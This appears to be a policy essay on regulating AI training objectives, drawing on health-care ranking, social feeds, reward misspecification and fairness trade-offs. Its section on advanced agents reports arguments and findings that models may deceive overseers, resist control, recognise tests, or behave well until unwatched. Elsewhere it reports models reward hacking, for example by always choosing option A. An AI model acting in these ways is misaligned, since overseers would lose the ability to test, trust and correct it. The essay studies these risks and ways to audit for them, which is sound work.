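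Patients at the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than expected from the comparison. The clinics were not chosen at random, and some of the researchers worked for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and was paid out of the savings. Still, if the result holds up, a hypothetical 2020 law requiring hospitals to rank patients by predicted illness would have blocked a better method, while a law that only banned using past spending as a measure of need would have allowed it. The evidence on harmful objectives therefore supports banning known bad targets more strongly than requiring particular good ones.

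### Preventing harm before it happens

The hospital's data cover about 100,000 patient-years, so about 3,000 of them fell in the top 3%. If the shares in the retraining experiment held throughout, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost would have given Black patients about 380 more of those places over three years, and the people selected would have been sicker on average. A rule in force in 2013 could have helped these patients, but the study appeared almost four years after the period ended.

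The value of prescribing training objectives depends on how long an audit would take and on what the regulator knows in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bad objective causes a health system to pass over 200 patients a month who should have had help, and that an audit takes 18 months to find the problem and get it fixed. By then, the system has passed over 3,600 patients. If there was a 25% chance that the regulator would have known to ban this objective beforehand, prescribing objectives would have spared 900 of them on average. This benefit has to be weighed against the harm to people when the regulator bans an objective that would have worked well.

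Delay can also make the harm harder to measure. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's ranking influences whom people follow and what they post. Over the years, the chronological feed may come to resemble the engagement feed, so an auditor comparing the two would find a smaller difference even as both got worse. It is unclear how much this happens, since other experiments have not found lasting effects of ranking on people's political attitudes.

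A regulator can often prevent the same harm without prescribing an objective, by having someone check the target before the system goes into use. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* applies this idea to the hospital case. The health system could have used its own claims data to project who would get places and how ill they were. The developer could have compared predicted cost with clinical records for each group, which would have exposed the problem. The article also warns that allocating places equally might not lead to equal enrolment, because enrolment also depends on whether staff can reach patients, speak their language and win their trust. Even with a prescribed objective, someone would still need to check who enrolled.

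The case for a rule is stronger once the problem is known. Since 2019 any health regulator could have known that past spending understates the needs of people who have trouble getting care. If the law relies on a separate audit of every new product, a mistake that the regulator already understands will keep harming patients. A ban on using past spending as a training target would also cover small developers whose products nobody studies.

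### Competition and the cost of checking

A rule that binds every firm can help those that would like to change their training objectives but fear losing business, because their competitors must make the same change. In Twitter's internal experiments, users spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. A company that abandoned engagement ranking alone would probably lose viewing time and advertising revenue to its rivals. Makers of care-management software face a similar problem if their customers mainly want to cut costs, because the model that predicted illness identified fewer of the most expensive patients than the model that predicted cost.

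Rules on objectives can also be fairer to firms that serve disadvantaged people. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that judging hospitals by death or readmission rates penalises those with many poor or non-White patients. Regulators can try to adjust for differences between patients, but the adjustments are difficult and open to dispute. A rule specifying which outcome a model must predict sets the same requirement for every hospital, whoever its patients are.

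An inspector can confirm a model's training objective fairly quickly if the firm has kept the training code and data. Kleinberg and colleagues note that an employer may not be able to say why a manager hired one salesperson over another, while a model's training code specifies exactly what it was trained to predict. But the code does not reveal how the finished model will behave, so the inspector can establish that the firm followed the rule without learning whether the rule helped anyone.

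Even a target that looks simple needs checking. Suppose the law required care-management models to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Hospitals would count these from diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. The new target could therefore understate the needs of some of the same patients as the old one. To find out by how much, an inspector would have to compare it with a measure that depends less on access to care, and even the blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used exist only for patients who had them. That comparison would make the inspection cost about as much as an audit.

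Inspectors may be able to compare targets with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which presents a method called AEquity, reports that the method could identify the least biased of the hospital study's three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The sample had equal numbers of Black and White patients, so an inspector would need to know patients' race. Someone would also still have to propose the candidate targets.

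The inspector's job is harder for social media. Platforms seldom have direct evidence of what users want, because few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. A company told to rank by stated preferences would have to train a model to guess most of them, partly from the same clicks and viewing times that the rule was meant to give less weight. The inspector would have to check who answered the surveys, how the company worded the questions and how well the model guessed the rest. A ban on "engagement" would be no simpler, since it would have to specify which of Twitter's ten signals counted. Replies, for example, are hard to classify because people use them both to insult strangers and to talk to friends.

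### Systems that nobody can test safely

Tests and audits both depend on people being able to notice and correct a system's failures. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that people will not be able to do this for some AI systems. They are concerned about long-term planning agents, which can plan over long periods far more effectively than people can.

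Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a long-term planning agent to maximise its reward, and people can withhold that reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent would have a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it had the chance, even without any hostility towards them, because it could collect more reward if nobody could cut it off. They think long-term planning agents trained in other ways would also have an incentive to deceive people and resist control. Osogami (2025) gives a general reason in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, which is that gaining control of one's surroundings is often the best way to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is.

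*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains that one can hardly test whether a system would escape human control without giving it an opportunity to do so. A real opportunity could make the test itself a disaster, while a capable agent might recognise a fake one and behave well until it gets a real one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

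Evidence now supports the worry that models can recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 models, published in November 2026, reported that the larger one showed more signs of detecting when it was under evaluation. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models in general were becoming harder to monitor. These findings make a good test result less reassuring, though neither means that the models are planning to escape, and a model that recognises a test might still behave as it would otherwise.

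One weak point in the argument for a ban is that it depends on a prediction about what training will produce. An agent that scores well on long tasks may not pursue reward in every situation, and Cohen and colleagues' reasoning about incentives cannot settle whether it will. Direct evidence is hard to get for the same reason that the tests are unsafe, so people's views depend largely on how much risk they will accept without that evidence.

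Regulators would also have to recognise a dangerous agent before it existed, which is the other weak point. Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources to make dangerous abilities possible. Osogami objects that the only specific measure they offer is the amount of training computation. Many agents get much of their planning ability from computation they do while running, for example by searching through thousands of possible plans, and a limit on training computation would not cover that.

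Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very little risk, the regulator allows 100. This rule would apply to any agent, however its developer trained it. It assumes that danger grows gradually with the number of steps, but an agent could conceivably do something irreversible as soon as it was able to.

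Neither proposal regulates objectives alone. If many different long-term goals give an agent a reason to resist control, banning one reward formula would achieve little. The argument supports government control before training, with the regulator considering the agent's objective along with its likely abilities and the computing power behind it.

### Audits drawn secretly from real use

Auditors may be able to keep measuring results even when models can recognise tests. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that they secretly choose some of the system's real cases instead of writing special test cases. Before the system starts work, the auditor picks at random which cases to examine, say 400 of the next 100,000. The auditor then publishes an encrypted commitment to that list, so that nobody can read it and the auditor cannot change it later without being caught. After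 the system has dealt with the cases, independent reviewers judge the chosen ones and the auditor reveals the list.

The method works because the system has no information about which cases the auditor chose, so it cannot behave better on those cases than on the rest. Proposition 2 of deVadoss's paper shows that the failure rate in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in actual use.

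In ordinary tests, a system may fail less often than it does in real use because it recognises that it is being tested. Let *p* be its failure rate in real use, *d* the chance that it recognises a test case, and *ε* the proportion of its usual failures that it avoids in the cases it recognises. The tester will see an average failure rate of *p*(1 − *dε*). For example, a system that fails 6% of the time in real use, recognises every test and then avoids 60% of its usual failures will appear to fail only 2.4% of the time.

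deVadoss calculates what this would mean for a regulator that allows a failure rate of at most 5%. The auditor examines 400 cases and passes the system if it finds no more than 11 failures. All the systems in the table ought to fail the audit, and the figures are the chance that they pass.

| True failure rate | System recognises half the tests | System recognises every test | Secret sample of real use |
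|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8.7% | 74.3% | 0.2% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 37.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |

These are calculations and simulations, and deVadoss has not tried the method on a real AI system. The method also needs conditions that may be hard to arrange. Someone must be able to tell afterwards whether the system handled a case correctly, which is easier for a program that either runs or crashes than for medical advice. The system must not be able to detect the reviewers while it is still making decisions. The reviewers must also be independent of the company, because a company that controls the verdicts can pass any audit.

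These conditions seem achievable for a hiring model or a customer-service chatbot, and keeping the audit secret would address much of the worry that systems recognise tests. Even for these systems, an audit of 400 cases could miss serious failures in a small group. The calculation also counts every failure equally, so a misspelled name counts as much as a deleted medical record, although deVadoss says weights for severity would be easy to add.

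Random sampling is much less useful against the dangers that worry Cohen and colleagues. If a system causes a disaster once in every 10,000 cases, a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing none. A larger sample would help, but the auditor can only find a disaster after it has happened. Osogami warns that an agent might also behave harmlessly until a certain date, or until its supervisors stopped watching. An auditor who sampled its work before then would measure its failure rate for that period accurately but learn nothing about its later behavior.

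## The case against prescribing objectives

The care-management study is good evidence that a bad training objective can harm people, but much weaker evidence that a government could write a good one. Most objections to prescribing objectives concern a government's ability to write them well.

### No written objective is complete

OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to circle a group of targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that rewards routinely differ from what their designers intend, because a reward, like a contract, is hard to specify completely.

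An ideal contract would state what each party owes in every possible circumstance, and economists have long accepted that nobody can write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps. The parties do not mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave gaps because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting takes effort, and because a court could not verify some of the facts. People who design rewards for AI systems have similar problems, and they also want some things that no known technique can teach a machine.

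Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Someone hired to move boxes will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract never mentions vases, because breaking it could mean a bill, a lost job or embarrassment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. A law that prescribes a training objective has the same weakness as the robot's reward. A judge can read a sensible exception into the law, but the training program optimises only the formula it is given.

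Strongly rewarding one measurable goal can also make other results worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from the economics of contracts, in which a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, if a regulator can measure a self-driving car's speed but not its courtesy to other drivers, the best training objective may reward speed only weakly or not at all.

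*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this worry as a theorem. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a system can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The designer gives the system a fixed formula that leaves out at least one attribute, and the system maximizes its score on that formula.

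In any final state the system settles on, every attribute that the formula omits must be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the formula rewards, and get a higher score, so that state would not be final.

Their example is a feed whose true value is the sum of four attributes, namely advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designer rewards only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is harder. The reward omits diversity, which is also hard to measure, and community well-being, which is the hardest. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that the two rewarded attributes stay equal to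 each other, as do the two omitted ones.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the formula | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the formula's score at first improves the feed, up to its best possible value of 20. After that, each further increase in the score does more harm than good. The last step raises the score by about 0.14 but takes 2 points from diversity and well-being.

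The loss is modest here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. Broadly, it assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then, if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, a system that fully optimises the formula will eventually bring the true value below any given level.

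A formula can also go wrong by rewarding steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a long time earning little. If the formula also rewards an intermediate step, the agent can average a twentieth of the final reward indefinitely by staying there, so it never goes on to the goal. A law that required a tutoring app's training to reward learning, plus a little extra for each completed lesson, might have a similar effect if the app could collect the extra reward by keeping pupils on easy lessons.

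These results fit feeds and agents, which change the world as they optimise, better than they fit credit models. Training a credit model only brings its predictions closer to past records, and the lender decides how to use them. The results also apply to objectives that firms choose themselves. A platform that rewards only advertising revenue leaves out more than the designer in the example did. The firm can change its formula faster than a regulator can, but it may not want to.

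Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to require the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable formula is a real gain. The second is for people to keep replacing the formula, each time rewarding whatever matters most at that point. This works if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world too much between reviews. A third remedy, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces through several earlier works, is to limit how hard the system optimises. In the table, that would mean stopping at the second row.

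A legislature could get much of the benefit of the first remedy by setting minimums that the firm must meet while pursuing its own objective. If the platform must keep diversity and community well-being at 4 or more each, it can still raise revenue and engagement quality to 5.8, for a true value of 19.7, close to the best possible. The regulator does not need to know the ideal minimum, since a minimum of 3 would still give 18.8. But a minimum of 7 would rule out any improvement on the starting feed. Someone would also have to measure community well-being, which is the hardest of the four to measure.

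### The same objective can produce different behaviour

Even a perfect training objective would not fully determine what a model does. Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training data, which are set by a number called the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones.

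The researchers found similar differences when they tested an eye-disease detection model on images from a type of camera that was not used in training. They call the problem underspecification. Many different models do equally well on the training task, and the task does not determine which one the developer gets.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found the same problem in a speech recogniser built on a language model. They adapted the model six times with the same data and objective, changing only the random seed. On recordings like those in the training data, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a public collection of more varied voices, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst on these. In another dataset, Black speakers had the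 highest error rate of any ethnic group, and that rate varied by 4.68 points between versions.

An inspector who compared the six versions would find that they all had the same objective. In a comparison of nine runs, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, while a design choice, how much the system compressed the audio, accounted for 8.3%. Compression mattered more for gaps by age and gender.

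Larger and more varied training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. With 460 hours of speech, the random seed caused more variation than compression did on 23 of 30 measures, but with 960 hours it did so on only 6.

Some research on the first stage of language-model training is more reassuring. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new versions of a family of small models and found that training mostly went the same way whatever the random seed, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones do not. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Large models may depend less on the seed at this stage, but adapting a finished model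 can bring the variation back, as in Ginjala and colleagues' study, where all six versions started from the same trained model.

Two models with the same score can disagree on most individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two versions of a language model that are each right 60% of the time but give the same answer in only 20% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the versions were deciding loan applications, four out of five applicants would get a different decision depending on which version the lender used.

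### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

A model can learn a goal that its developers never intended, even when they reward it correctly every time. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a program rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored it. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and running right seems to have been easier to learn.

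Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show that this can happen without reinforcement learning. They gave a large language model ten worked examples of arithmetic with letters in place of some numbers. In every example, the model had to ask for two missing values before answering. When they asked it to work out 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions. Only correct answers were rewarded, but the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on questions with the answers shuffled. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. The same model trained on shuffled answers got about 67% right.

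Some of the models could still do the maths. For one model with 3 billion parameters, another AI system rated the written reasoning as supporting the correct solution in about 66% of cases, even though the model chose a wrong option. A simpler check, which searched the reasoning for the correct number, gave a figure of 19%. The larger models in the same family mostly did not use the shortcut, and the largest had only 14 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how common the problem is in today's leading systems.

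Developers can reduce the problem by varying the training data. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it also helps to train on situations where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score, since these tend to reveal that it has learned the wrong goal. Both remedies leave the reward unchanged, so a law that prescribed only the reward would not require them.

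This objection is much weaker against a ban on a target known to be bad. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish faults that vary between identically trained models from faults caused by the training task itself. The hospital software's fault came from its target, so any model that predicted cost accurately would have shared it.

### Correcting one fault can cause another

A legislature might accept that it cannot write a whole objective and instead require a term that corrects one known fault. But the system may then find another way to get a high score.

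The models that predict which chatbot answers people prefer, known as reward models, tend to favour long answers even when the extra length adds nothing. An obvious correction is to subtract a penalty for length, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens when developers do so. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to maximise

new reward = original reward − *λ* × (number of tokens ÷ 100),

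where a token is a word or part of a word and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. They used values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Average result | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence that the model expresses | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that it is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly in its own words | 56% | 41% |

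The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and much less accurate, probably because expressing doubt takes extra words. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. The model's scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked.

Suppose a law required chatbot developers to penalise flattery. An inspector could find the penalty in the code and confirm that the model flattered people less, without noticing that it had become worse at answering their questions.

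Developers commonly check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a collection can reliably distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the fault elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows how good every answer really is. This is because training can lead the chatbot to write answers quite unlike those in the collection.

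Testers can determine whether the correction worked by comparing the chatbot's answers after training with and without it, if they also measure other features that might have changed. In a review of 30 published works on such corrections, none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had worked without side effects.

The training experiment used one small model and one reward model, and it found no significant change in how readily the small model gave in to users who disagreed with it. It shows that a correction can backfire, but not how often. Some corrections will be worth making even if they cause a smaller problem elsewhere. Corrections can also backfire when a firm makes them voluntarily or a regulator orders them after an outcome audit. But a statute adds delay, because a firm that notices the side effect may have to keep the required penalty until the law changes.

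### One formula for many uses

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare general-purpose models to Swiss army knives. They point out that AI systems vary in design, in use and in the problems they cause. A model that misreads a cancer scan has little in common with one that brakes a car too late. They cite one count of more than 1,300 non-military uses in the US federal government alone by 2023, and a study that sorted people's uses of large language models into at least a hundred categories. They conclude that a single set of detailed prescriptions cannot work for general-purpose models. They are also sceptical of performance standards and liability for these models, and would rather require firms to manage their own risks.

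Opponents of prescribing objectives accept that regulators can often write detailed specifications for tools with one function, such as a model that classifies tumours. The EU's rule that banks must predict default over the next year is workable because every bank it covers does the same task. Even for a chatbot, a narrow ban could apply across many uses. A law could forbid developers from rewarding a model when a user returns the next day, whether the user wanted help with an essay or with code.

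A formula that works well today may not work well later, as the Washington clinics' change in how they rank patients suggests. People who write contracts often plan to renegotiate once they know more, or rely on a court to supply missing terms. A legislature could do something similar by stating a purpose, letting an agency choose the target, and making that choice expire after three years. But firms would then have to retrain their models more often, and a few officials would have much more power over what those models optimise.

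### When every firm makes the same mistake

Suppose ten companies make care-management software, and each has a 20% chance of choosing a harmful target. On average, two of the ten choose badly. If a regulator chooses for all of them and also has a 20% chance of error, the average is still two, but all ten products are harmful one time in five. If the companies chose independently, that would happen about one time in ten million. A better-informed regulator with a 10% chance of error would halve the average, but all ten products would still be harmful one time in ten.

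Shared mistakes are worse for the people they affect. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.1% of them. If the lenders all make the same mistakes, all three refuse the same 10%. Shared mistakes are also harder to discover. Researchers could evaluate the Washington clinics' new method partly because other clinics had kept the old one.

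Real firms, however, do not choose their objectives independently. Many health systems predicted cost although no law required it. Firms also copy each other and buy from the same suppliers. A common objective also does not make every model's mistakes identical, since models trained in the same way can still differ. The risk of uniform error is therefore a matter of degree, and it is greatest for faults caused by the target itself.

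The regulator may also choose an objective for political reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that any rule for combining everyone's interests requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and so will conflict with some people's values. This matters a great deal for a feed or chatbot, though little for the definition of a loan default. China's requirement to spread "positive energy" shows how a government can use rules on ranking to promote content it favours. The US order on "ideological neutrality" affects only what federal agencies buy, but a vendor's compliance still depends partly on what officials consider ideological. If the law prescribed the formula for every feed, a new government could change what everyone saw by amending the law. Leaving the choice to companies still requires value judgements, but spreads them among more people.

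A regulator can ban a training objective knowing only that it does harm, but to require one, it has to know that the objective is better than the alternatives, including some that nobody has tried. A ban also leaves firms free to choose different replacements, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

A firm banned from using one objective may switch to a very similar one. A health system barred from predicting total cost might predict avoidable cost, because it still wants to save money. Even that minimal change would have achieved a little over half the increase in the Black share of selected patients that Obermeyer and colleagues got by predicting illness. Bans can be political too, and a vague ban on "harmful" or "biased" objectives could give officials as much discretion as a required formula.

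### Audits also depend on a chosen measure

Several of these objections also apply to outcome audits. An auditor has to decide what to measure, and, like the teachers paid by test scores, a firm penalized for a bad result has reason to improve that result at the expense of others. An auditor who measured only the length of a chatbot's answers would have missed the fall in accuracy that Lamparth and colleagues found. If every auditor had to use the same measure, they could all miss the same harm.

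Mishra and colleagues tried to repair their models with 200 more training steps on shuffled answers. They warn that a repaired model can look normal on maths questions while still favouring option A elsewhere. An auditor who tested only maths could therefore miss the problem. In two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the repaired version still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions, in a small test of 50.

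An auditor who left out general-knowledge questions can add them the next year without making any firm retrain its model. If the law prescribes the training objective, however, correcting an oversight means changing the law and then every model trained under it.

### Which objective rules survive

| Objection | Rules it counts against most | Rules it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| No written objective is complete | A required formula for a feed or agent, especially one that is hard to change | Bans, floors beneath the firm's own objective, and required targets for simple predictions |
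| The objective does not settle the behaviour | Any objective rule that serves as the only safeguard | Bans on targets whose fault appears in every well-trained model, and other rules if someone also tests the model |
| Correcting one fault can cause another | A required term aimed at one fault, and to a lesser extent a ban that a firm can meet with a close substitute | Required terms whose side effects someone measures and whose weight the regulator can change quickly |
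| One formula cannot suit many uses or last long | A required objective for general-purpose models | Required targets for single-purpose tools, with regular review, and narrow bans |
| Every firm may make the same mistake | Required targets, and required terms that embody a disputed value | Bans on targets with good evidence of harm |

None of the five objections rules out requiring firms to disclose or justify an objective, because firms still choose it themselves. Among rules that would change what firms optimise, the strongest case is for a narrow ban on a target with a documented fault, such as using past spending to measure patients' need for care. The weakest case is for requiring a set formula in a chatbot or social-media feed, since all five objections apply.

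## What a fixed objective does to small groups

A law that fixes a whole training objective also fixes how much each person counts in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's model screens 100,000 people a year for a disease, and 2% of them belong to a group in which the disease looks unusual on a scan. The developer has trained two versions of the model.

| | Error rate, majority | Error rate, group | Errors among 98,000 in the majority | Errors among 2,000 in the group | Average error |
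|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 4,900 | 600 | 5.5% |
| Model B | 5.5% | 10% | 5,390 | 200 | 5.59% |

If the law requires developers to minimise the average error, this developer must choose model A. Model B would cut the group's error rate by two-thirds and raise everyone else's by half a percentage point, but it makes 90 more errors in total, and the formula counts every error equally. Model B becomes the better choice if the group makes up more than about 2.4% of cases, or if a mistake about someone in the group does more than about 1.23 times as much harm as a mistake about anyone else.

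A law could require equal error rates instead. Models A and B would both fail, while a model with a 30% error rate for everyone would comply. Compared with model A, it would misdiagnose 24,500 more people in the majority without helping anyone in the group.

Under a worst-group objective, the developer minimises the error rate of whichever group fares worst, and so would choose model B. But the disease might be so hard to detect in this group that no model can get the group's error rate below 25%. Suppose the developer must then choose between a model that errs on 5% of the majority and 26% of the group, and one that errs on 24% of the majority and 25% of the group. The law would require the second, which misdiagnoses 20 fewer people in the group but 18,620 more in the majority.

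### Four formulas

In the table, *w* is the group's share of cases, *e*<sub>1</sub> is the majority's error rate and *e*<sub>2</sub> is the group's.

| Objective | What the developer minimises | Model A or model B? | 5% and 26%, or 24% and 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1 − *w*)*e*<sub>1</sub> + *we*<sub>2</sub> | A | 5% and 26% |
| Parity constraint | The average, as long as the gap between *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> stays within a limit | B with a limit of 5 points, neither with a limit of 1 | 24% and 25% with either limit |
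| Worst-group | The larger of *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> | B | 24% and 25% |
| Reweighted average | (1 − *w*)*e*<sub>1</sub> + *kwe*<sub>2</sub> | B if *k* is above about 1.23 | 5% and 26% unless *k* is above 931 |

In the last row, *k* is the number of errors in the majority that count as much as one error in the group. Setting *k* at 10 gives the answer most people would probably consider sensible in both cases. The regulator would have to defend the number 10 in public, but the other formulas also imply an unstated rate of exchange between errors in the two groups.

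Parity constraints differ in what they equalise across groups. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay. The constraint in the screening example equalises overall error rates. A model can easily meet one of these constraints while violating the others.

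*Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, describes GroupDRO as the standard way to train for the worst-off group. GroupDRO repeatedly measures each group's loss during training and shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss. In effect, this is a reweighted average with no cap on *k*, so the majority can lose a lot while the worst-off group gains little.

GroupDRO requires a group label for every training case. Other methods need fewer of these labels. One trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the cases the model got wrong. Another retrains only the last layer of the network.

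### Good averages in medical imaging

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a model that looks for hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Overall, the model found 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type. The model had found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90% of the 38 subtle fractures. Cervical fractures made up an eighth of the total, but at these rates they account for about 7 of the 12 fractures it missed.

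A category such as "fracture" contains distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and good results on the common kinds can hide bad results on the others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification.

A group's small size is only one cause of poor performance. The researchers also tested a model that sorts X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random abnormal image higher than a random normal one. Images showing metal hardware were only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the model did best on them, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.91 overall. Its AUC was only 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which was present in 43% of abnormal cases. The signs of this disease are subtle, and it was originally labelled abnormal only 60% of the time. Giving these images more weight in training would not correct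 the labels, and a method that concentrates on the cases the model got wrong might even reinforce the labelling mistakes.

### Levelling down

The model that errs on 30% of everyone is an extreme case of levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, finds that many fairness methods have this effect, and that some make every group worse off. They trace the problem to how researchers measure fairness. If the only measure is the gap between groups, a developer can close it by harming one group as easily as by helping the other. They also find that researchers do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify levelling down in practice, and propose looking at the harm to each group instead.

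A well-drafted parity rule would avoid the worst of this. If the developer also had to minimise the average error, it would look for the lowest error rate that both groups could share. But if it already had model B, the easiest way to comply would be to make the model less accurate for the majority until their error rate also reached 10%. That would cause 4,410 more misdiagnoses without lowering the smaller group's error rate.

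Some policymakers might still accept lower accuracy in exchange for equality. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) defines one model as better than another if it is at least as accurate for each group, has a gap that is no larger, and improves on at least one of these three measures. By this definition, model B is not better than the model that errs on 10% of everyone, because model B has a gap. The 10% model is better than the 30% model. A regulator could therefore use the definition to reject models that achieve equality with needlessly high error rates, but would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for equality.

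Their main results concern selective labels, where outcomes are missing for people a lender refused. They show how to test, under certain measures of accuracy and fairness, whether a better model must exist whatever the missing outcomes would have been. If one must exist, they can construct a model that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in approval rates. They have not yet published applications to real data.

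Whether levelling down is reasonable depends a good deal on what the model is used to decide. If a hospital's care programme has a fixed number of places, taking places from one group frees them for another. But making a scan less accurate for most patients does not help the rest.

### Effects that arrive later

A rule that brings a small group more loans may still leave it worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analyses a mathematical model in which each decision changes people's later prospects. In this model, common fairness rules do not generally improve a group's position over time, and can harm it in cases where a lender without such a rule would not.

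Suppose a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of default is below 25%. A small group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 have a 5% chance of default, 200 have a 15% chance and 500 have a 50% chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

| Rule | Share of the group approved | Average change in credit score across the group |
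|---|---|---|
| None, so the lender approves anyone with a default risk below 9% | 30% | +12 |
| Same approval rate as the majority, which is 50% | 50% | +16 |
| Same approval rate as the majority, which is 90% | 90% | −4 |

The same parity rule helps the group in one case and harms it in the other only because the majority gets a different number of loans.

Liu and colleagues also found that a natural form of measurement error widens the range of conditions in which fairness rules do well. For instance, if a lender's records make members of the group look riskier than they are, some of the people the rule forces it to approve will be good borrowers. A legislator would want to know how accurate the records are for the group before deciding on the rule.

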